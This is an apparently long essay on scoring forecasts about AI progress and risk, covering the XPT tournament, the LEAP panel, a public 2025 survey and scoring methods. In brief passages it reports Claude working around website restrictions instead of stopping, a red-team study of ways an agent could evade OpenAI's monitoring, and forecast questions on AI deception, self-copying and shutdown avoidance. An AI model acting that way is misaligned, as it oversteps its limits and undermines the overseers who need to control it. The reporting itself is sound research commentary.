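| Developers disable a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2030 | 30% | 5% | Claude got around restrictions, and Anthropic cut internet access in tests | Open | Yes: concerned, 6 to 1. No: skeptics, 1.4 to 1 |
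| METR or a similar group finds that AI can plan to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, by 2030 | 25% | 1% | Related findings, none covering all three abilities | Open | Yes: concerned, 25 to 1. No: skeptics, 1.3 to 1 |
| An AI system behaves deceptively, on any of three conditions, by 2030* | 66% | 32% | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | Arguably, since before the survey | Yes: concerned, 2.1 to 1. No: skeptics, 2 to 1 |
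| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment, by 2030 | 80% | 10% | Calls for a law covering the most advanced models | Open, except on the most literal reading | Yes: concerned, 8 to 1. No: skeptics, 4.5 to 1 |
| The US adopts five of Muehlhauser's twelve policies by 2030 | 36% | 50% | Depends on a count of all twelve | Open | Yes: skeptics, 1.4 to 1. No: concerned, 1.3 to 1 |
| A robot assembles a complex model car by 2030 | 20% | 5% | Humanoid robot packs car parts | Open | Yes: concerned, 4 to 1. No: skeptics, 1.2 to 1 |
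| Two of three signs of AI-led research appear by 2026 | none | none | AI does much research at OpenAI, but the criteria concern other things | Open | No forecasts from both groups to compare |

*From the tree study. The figures are averages for its experts and superforecasters. The others are medians from the collaboration.

If the deception question counts as a yes, it favors the concerned side about as much as the mathematics question favors the skeptics, so the two together would barely change an observer's view.

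The difficulty with the coding question is the word "reliably". Alpöge's first proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and a computer checked all of it, but a proof isn't the sort of program most people have in mind. On ordinary software, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept its changes. Rosenberg and colleagues left the criteria for this question to a page on Metaculus. The way the question resolves makes little difference, because the groups' forecasts were so close.

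The deep-learning revenue question is an exception to the pattern of early yeses, since it can't resolve yes before 2030 but would resolve no after one slow two-year period. Doubling every two years from 2023 to 2030 means growing about elevenfold. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported that the company's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the question depends on figures for the whole market from any of four named research firms, which may define deep learning differently. The criteria don't make clear whether one firm has to report every doubling or a judge may use a different firm for each period.

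One half of the shutdown question's criteria has nearly been met. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. That resembles one of the listed behaviors. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. This is a serious step, but it isn't an attempt to disable or destroy a model.

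Two recent findings come close to what the question about copying and shutdown requires. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described several ways an AI agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reported that both models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network unaided. Neither reported that models have all three abilities the question requires. The criteria also let each evaluator decide what counts as "effective", so whether the question resolves yes may depend on which group reports first and how strict it is.

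Mandatory testing was still under active debate in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include outside testing of frontier models. The robot question requires a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari or an equivalent. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on real production lines with 96% success. A yes resolution may now depend partly on whether anyone has a robot attempt the assembly.

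The two questions on Muehlhauser's proposals are the best evidence of how much wording can matter. The ten-minute version required at least four of the twelve proposals to be "being implemented" by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this 65% and the median skeptic 15%. The one-hour version required the government to have "formally implemented" at least five by the end of 2030, and the medians were 36% for concerned participants and 50% for skeptics.

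If the government formally adopts five of the policies by the start of 2030, both versions will resolve yes. The first will favor the concerned side by 4.3 to 1, and the second will favor the skeptics by 1.4 to 1. Requiring five policies instead of four should have lowered the skeptics' forecast, but it more than tripled, and the extra months can hardly explain that. Perhaps the skeptics decided after an hour with the list that some of the proposals were easy, or perhaps the longer criteria, which accept executive orders as evidence, made a yes look more likely. It would be a mistake to draw conclusions about anyone's judgment from either version alone.

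### Rules for a question writer

These cases suggest some practical rules.

- Look for the cheapest possible yes. Before publishing, someone should try to resolve the question yes using only events that have already happened. This would have caught the deception and testing questions.
- Write "because of" if that is what you mean, and say what evidence will establish the cause. The shutdown question could require a public statement from the developer that it disabled a system in response to the behavior, with tests and routine retirements excluded.
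- Decide whether AI acting on instructions counts. Much of what worried the experts is now happening because people ask for it.
- Use several thresholds. Separate questions about AI disasters with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths would register an event that a single high threshold misses, and they would show whether two forecasters disagree about small accidents or only about huge ones.
- Set yearly deadlines as well as a final one, so that noes arrive along with the yeses.
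- Put the full criteria in the question, with an exact date and a rule for missing data. Many of the collaboration's questions say only "by 2030", while others specify January 1 or December 31 of that year. In the tree study's list, one question filed under 2027 has criteria that run to 2030, and one filed under 2030 has criteria that run to 2050.
- Ask panels what happened, and avoid asking them how much safer the world has become. Both camps should help choose the members.
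- Try two wordings on the same forecasters. If the forecasts change as much as they did for Muehlhauser's proposals, the question needs more work before anyone's score depends on it.

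## Scoring forecasters on the questions that have resolved

The XPT is still the best place to look for a link between accuracy and worry about AI, because the same people forecast both the next few years and the chance of extinction by 2100. It ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI and extinction, so the two figures are probably swapped.

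The table gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the 29 or 30 experts who specialized in AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
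| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' probabilities of extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, but both gave survival a chance of more than 99.9%, so surviving until then will hardly favor either group. Any evidence for either group has to come from the other questions.

### Experts and superforecasters did equally well

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September, reports almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and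 experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where these rules are hard to beat. Anyone can apply the rules without a view of how the world works, so matching them is weak evidence that a forecaster's view is good.

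The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. The gain from combining forecasts was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so a policymaker who wanted accurate short-range forecasts would have gained far more by taking the median of many forecasts than by choosing the right kind of expert.

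### Four results on AI

The two groups tied overall, but there were large misses in both directions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer on both questions below. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

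Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is the collection of exams in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
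| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. Someone who began with no preference would end up more than 98% confident in the experts' probabilities.

But the results weren't independent. The same improvements in language models led to all four, so anyone who expected slow progress would have been wrong about each of them for the same reason.

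A simple model roughly illustrates how much this matters. Suppose both groups agreed that each result had an 80% chance if progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow, and disagreed only about how likely fast progress was. The experts' four forecasts average 24.6% and the superforecasters' average 9.7%, which would imply that the experts gave fast progress a 26% chance and the superforecasters gave it 6%.

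The first result then favors the experts by 2.5 to 1. It is also evidence of fast progress, so the experts should raise their forecast of the next result to 69% and the superforecasters should raise theirs to 44%. The second result therefore favors the experts by only 1.6 to 1, the third by about 1.05 to 1, and the fourth by almost nothing. Together the four results favor the experts by about 4 to 1. Treating the same average forecasts as independent would have given 41 to 1.

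The assumptions in this model are invented, and the true ratio is very uncertain because nobody asked the participants how likely all four results were together. If the experts thought the results would either all occur or all fail to occur, while the superforecasters thought them unrelated, the evidence would favor the experts by nearly 2,800 to 1. If those assumptions were swapped, it would favor the superforecasters by more than 11 to 1. There is no particular reason to think the groups differed so much about this, and if both thought the results would all occur or all fail to occur, the ratio would be 3.7 to 1. A ratio near 4 to 1 therefore seems reasonable.

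Even that may be generous. A benchmark score can land almost anywhere, so a probability for "the achieved outcome" must cover a range, presumably every score at least as high as the real one. Comparing such probabilities always favors whoever expected more progress. A forecaster whose best guess was exactly right would have given that range about 50%, while one who guessed far too high might have given it 90%. Here both groups guessed too low, so the experts were closer, but the ratios exaggerate how much closer. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, comparing the heights of the curves at the actual scores would cut the combined ratio for the three benchmarks from 17:1 to about 6:1, before any allowance for the benchmarks' common cause.

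The four results also stand out partly because they were surprising. A skeptic could pick the hydrogen and carbon capture questions from the same list and make the experts look credulous about technology. I would still give the AI questions more weight in a dispute about AI, but whoever scores the forecasts should make that judgment about relevance before seeing which forecasters did better.

Correcting the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI would not bring them very close to the experts on extinction. In a survey after the tournament, they put extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, up from 0.225% without that assumption. The experts said 6%, up from 2%, so their estimate was still six times as high under the same assumption.

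### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions correlated with their forecasts of the various long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This counts against the claim that worried people are simply bad forecasters, and against the same claim about unworried people. It doesn't rule out a moderate relationship between forecasting skill and worry. With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.15 about one time in twenty. The accuracy scores are also noisy. If lasting skill explained only 30% of the variation in them, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.15, roughly the smallest correlation the tournament could detect.

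The narrow range of skill among the forecasters and the mix of subjects in the score would also weaken any correlation. Nearly everyone in the tournament forecast far better than the public, so there were few bad forecasters whose opinions might have differed. The same outlook may also help on one subject and hurt on another. Someone who expects technology to advance quickly would have gained on the AI benchmarks and lost on hydrogen, ending up in the middle. Separate correlations for AI and climate questions could show a pattern that the combined score hides, although each would depend on fewer questions.

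There is a more basic difficulty. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. A passage from the original report, which a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If the two sides gave nearly the same answers, their scores had to be nearly the same, whatever happened. A near-zero correlation is then mostly a fact about the questions. (The four AI results divided experts from superforecasters, which isn't the same as dividing worried people from unworried ones.)

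The horizon was also short, at most about three years. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to test whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on extinction. The groups do disagree on one of those questions. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would therefore favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

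### A panel that keeps answering

The institute's newer project, LEAP, covers only AI and is due to run for three years. Each month it surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

One of its early questions has already resolved yes. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met that condition in November 2026, more than thirteen years before the deadline. 60% is a respectable forecast for an event that happened, and someone who had said 95% would gain a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1 over the median expert. The experts probably got the date wrong, but the question had a single deadline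 in 2040, so we can't tell how much of the 60% they had placed before 2027.

In the spring of 2026, the panel answered a question with a closer deadline. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI system can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. All three medians were almost certainly too low, and they were too close together for this question to help distinguish the better forecasters.

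The same survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts', which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 against 2050.

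This makes it risky to keep judging superforecasters by the XPT's AI results. In 2022 they expected slower progress than experts did, but by 2026 the difference had almost gone, and on some questions it had reversed. One of those questions was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes LEAP median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

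In October 2025 the leading language model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports. The question may still be open, because matching the superforecasters doesn't count as beating them. The superforecasters' date looks the best of the three, though they were forecasting a contest they know better than anyone else.

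LEAP may eventually be a better test than the XPT, because the same people keep answering questions on one subject. But the published summary of the 2026 survey compares groups and doesn't relate individuals' accuracy to their fear of catastrophe.

### A public survey on 2025

The newsletter AI Digest ran a simpler exercise, a public survey that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 and was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The 421 respondents came mostly through the newsletter and posts on X. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often those ranges did.

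| Question | Before | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
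| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

These forecasts were accurate on benchmarks but not on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using an August number for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion.

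Four more questions, closer to the subject of catastrophe, were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. The largest error was on biological threats, where respondents doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise. On this very small sample, the crowd was better at predicting test scores than at predicting when a developer would call its models dangerous.

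The survey provides little evidence on whether worried people forecast better. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction, so even a random ranking would put worried people in about three-quarters of the top places. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, but didn't make the same comparison for views on risk. On the benchmarks, the group that expected it later did slightly better, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2 and the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39).

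### The authors of AI 2027

Some of the best-known people in the survey work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes very dangerous. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three staff members out of 413 people. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Three people picked at random would all land in the top tenth about one time in a thousand. Other prominent forecasters did well too, with Ajeya Cotra third and Peter Wildeford 14th.

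These three therefore have a track record, at least over one year, which people with alarming scenarios are usually criticized for lacking. But the list includes only staff who chose to be named. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he judged the answers and chose the scoring method. The three did especially well on Cybench, where progress beat the crowd's forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the crowd expected. On their worst questions, they had all expected AI to improve faster than it did.

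A year later the project decided that its forecasts of more advanced AI had been too slow. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier, but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 moved them much earlier. All the forecasters in that update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

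This revision shouldn't count as a success or a failure, because nothing has resolved and the people who changed the forecast also judged the evidence for changing it. It does provide a strong claim with an early deadline. Suppose one author gives 60% to arrival by the end of 2027 and a skeptic gives 5%. Arrival by then would favor the author by 12 to 1, and no arrival by then would favor the skeptic by 2.4 to 1. The exception for a slowdown weakens the test, because a serious effort to slow AI would leave the forecast unscored. Judges would also have to agree on what counts as replacing the best researchers.

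### Metaculus and the crowd

Metaculus has a longer record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions there on AI progress, with horizons of six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 and found no overall tendency among forecasters to overestimate or underestimate progress.

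Together with the later contests, this suggests that the direction of people's errors depends on the period. The Metaculus crowd of 2019 made errors with no clear lean, the XPT participants of 2022 expected far too little progress, the AI Digest respondents of late 2024 were about right on benchmarks, and the LEAP panel of 2026 again expected too little on METR's measure. These were different people answering different questions. Still, a forecaster who looks prescient because AI happened to speed up may look reckless if it slows down, so one good year isn't enough to show real insight.

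The discussion of the XPT's results includes weak evidence that accurate forecasters tend to see more risk from AI. A commenter listed forecasters who had stood out in a 2023 contest run by Scott Alexander, or who otherwise seemed reliably accurate. The list included the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and possibly Wildeford, all of whom put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the list was tiny, that its members influence each other, and that someone who shares their worries is more likely to notice the pattern. The list is enough to refute the claim that all accurate forecasters think the risk is negligible, but it shows little else.

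### Choices in the scoring

Two honest analysts could rank people differently from the same forecasts, depending largely on the *baseline* they compare scores with. XPT participants look highly skilled compared with the public but unremarkable compared with a trend line. When deciding between two people's views of AI, the most useful baseline for each person is the other's forecast on the same question, because this removes the luck that both share.

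The scoring rule also affects how much each question counts. If we treat the four AI results in the XPT as events that either happened or didn't, the experts gain most on QuALITY (0.32) and least on the Mathematical Olympiad (0.12) under the Brier score. Under the log score, they gain most on the Olympiad (1.32) and least on QuALITY (0.77). The log score is so sensitive to small probabilities that a single unlikely event can dominate the result.

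Giving every question equal weight is a choice as well. On the Brier score, the experts' average lead on the four AI results is 0.24. If the superforecasters were better by only 0.028 on each of the other 34 questions, the two groups would tie. Whether that tie is relevant to AI depends on how much weight one thinks a forecast of hydrogen prices should get, which can't be determined from the total score.

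Weighting questions equally is a bigger problem when they are correlated, because the subject with the most questions has the most influence on the score. Five of the eleven questions in the AI Digest survey were about benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks scores on those benchmarks may largely reflect one underlying level of ability. One remedy is to average the scores on related questions and count the average once. The five benchmark questions together would then count as much as the single question on revenue, which may be too little. It would be better to ask forecasters for the probability of several results occurring together, as McCaslin and colleagues did with their tree, and score that.

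Missing answers can also make average scores misleading. Every question in the AI Digest survey was optional, and 380 people answered the one on RE-Bench but only 317 answered the one on revenue. Suppose Ann answers one easy question and gets a Brier score of 0.05. Ben gets 0.04 on the same question and 0.40 on a hard one that Ann skipped. Ben's average is 0.22, so he looks much worse than Ann, although he did better on the only question they both answered.

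Filling Ann's gap with the crowd's median is also unfair. In the XPT, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, so people would score well by leaving hard questions blank.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov 2023) describes adjustments for difficulty that range from comparing each score with the average on that question to statistical models of the kind used for school exams. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* explains the adjustment ForecastBench uses, which estimates how hard each question was and reduces the penalty for doing badly on a hard one. For some questions, ForecastBench uses a model that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Such adjustments make Ann and Ben comparable only if a forecaster's skill is about the same on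 every subject. If Ann knows benchmarks and Ben knows business, no adjustment can show how Ann would have done on revenue questions.

Scores also depend on when a forecaster answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of the AI Digest survey, and the best known score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% too high. Kokotajlo placed 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. Cotra came third without knowing about o3. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about registering predictions on December 13, a week before the announcement.

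A scoring formula can't correct for who takes part. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts in the XPT dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the report as finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Because that movement takes AI risk unusually seriously, the experts' median of 3% may be higher than a broader sample would give. If the experts who left were less worried or less accurate than those who stayed, both the 3% and the tie in accuracy would partly reflect who had the patience to finish. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for anyone to comment on it.

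## Checking the forecasts that will never resolve

Resolving indicator questions never tests P(U|c), the last probability on a branch of a conditional tree. Researchers can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent and how well the forecaster predicts what other people will say.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and gives a 40% chance of a major AI accident by 2030. She would put catastrophe at 15% after an accident and 2% without one. The weighted average of those two is lower than her 10%:

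0.40 × 15% + 0.60 × 2% = 7.2%

If she bet on all her numbers, she would lose money whatever happened. She would pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if there is a catastrophe. She would also sell two tickets, one for $6 that is worth $100 if a catastrophe follows an accident, and one for $1.20 that is worth $100 if a catastrophe comes without an accident. The payouts would cancel, so she would lose $2.80.

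Changing any one of the four numbers would remove the contradiction. The last column shows how informative the accident question would then be to her, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Number she changes | From | To | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe overall | 10% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe after an accident | 15% | 22% | 17% |
| Catastrophe without an accident | 2% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
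| Chance of an accident | 40% | 62% | 8.4% |

The arithmetic doesn't show which number was wrong, and the value of the question changes sixfold depending on which one is corrected. The software in the conditional-tree study flagged contradictions, but a hurried forecaster could fix one by changing whichever number was easiest. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers calculated the fourth number themselves, so most contradictions of this kind could not appear.

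Consistency can also require people who change one forecast to change another. In the survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. These figures imply at most a 22.5% chance that it would arrive by then. By 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected it by 2047, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2070. Anyone who accepted that higher chance and kept the 1% estimate would have to put the overall chance of extinction at 0.5% or more. This comparison is rough because medians from different people needn't be consistent and the surveys may have defined the technology differently.

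Researchers can also check how much a forecast moves over time. If a forecaster is consistent and currently gives a probability of P, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to P × (1 − P) by the time the question resolves. For a forecast of 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 40% and back, twice, has already reached 0.16 but is still at 20%. One such case could be bad luck, but a group whose members all did this would probably be overreacting to news.

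How a question asks for a probability can matter more than any of this. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and are probably less affected. But Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

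Passing the averaging test is no evidence about the size of the risk. The repaired forecasts of 7.2%, 15% and 2% are consistent, and so are 0.072%, 0.15% and 0.02%. The test can catch careless forecasters on either side of the debate, but careful skeptics and careful pessimists will both pass.

### Predicting other people's predictions

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. That median is known as soon as the other group finishes, even if the question is about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people forecast as well under this rule as when the prize depends on the outcome.

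In June 2021, researchers asked 1,479 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices, temperatures and the number of earthquakes. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible ranges, which left 1,284 in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed on accuracy for $100 prizes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third was a control group, with five winners drawn at random.

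The researchers scored errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, with lower scores being better. The median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both are clearly better than the third. The superforecasters scored −0.87.

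On a second measure, which also counted the ends of each person's range, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). This measure penalizes a wide range even if the uncertainty is real. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions, so the gap may not reflect worse judgment.

The reciprocal group doesn't seem to have guessed what superforecasters would say. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, while the group trying to match them said 122,000 and the accuracy group said 118,000. Most people probably just made their own best guess, as the designers wanted. The prize seems to have made them try harder, but it didn't make them as skilled as the superforecasters.

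The second study was about questions with no checkable answer. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. They had to imagine each policy starting immediately with everything else equal, so that their estimates wouldn't reflect governments' tendency to adopt strict rules when things are already going badly. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their estimate and the other team's median.

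The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. But their combined forecasts of deaths without any new policy were far too low. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, and there were nearly 379,000. They expected about 110,000 for all of 2021, and there were nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Agreement between the teams therefore didn't guarantee accuracy, even though the forecasters had excellent records.

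### When honesty pays

Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain the incentives with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, reaching 100 million takes a quick search, and reaching 500 million takes serious modeling. If all three give any one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the rule by itself gives them no reason to do the work.

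Now suppose everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modeling, and believes that people who do it will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modeling too. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this in terms of a *Schelling point*, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. The accurate answer is the Schelling point if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy.

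The assumption fails if a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% does best by reporting 1%. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

Private information causes the same difficulty. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language might ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But anyone who finds the article also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

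For AI risk, the worst problem may be that everyone knows roughly what the other side thinks. Karger and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper on existential risk that the method fails if forecasters can copy a stereotype of the other team's views. Since the XPT results came out in 2023, forecasters can look up what superforecasters said about extinction from AI instead of having to work it out, as they did in 2022.

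### Two related methods

*Bayesian truth serum*, which the behavioral scientist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say AI catastrophe is more likely than not, while the typical prediction was 20%. Each person in that minority scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each person in the majority scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Predicting the split well also raises a person's score.

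Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method can reward people for stating a minority opinion. It rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each person should expect their true answer to be surprisingly common. The proof requires a large panel whose members started from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have since learned. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, though an honest answer about extinction may still be wrong.

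*Proxy scoring* replaces the missing outcome with something researchers can observe sooner, such as the median forecast that superforecasters will give in 2030. Under a squared-error score, forecasters do best by reporting the value they expect the proxy to have. This matches their true belief only if they expect the proxy to be right on average. A later forecast can take into account several years of news that another group's forecast today can't. But forecasters who think superforecasters will still underestimate the risk in 2030 do best by reporting a lower risk than they believe is correct.

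### Forecasts of others in the XPT

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and superforecasters would forecast. Scores depended on the predictions about other people, so participants' own long-range forecasts did not directly affect their scores.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The table compares the median forecasts of the top fifth with those of their whole group.

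| | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
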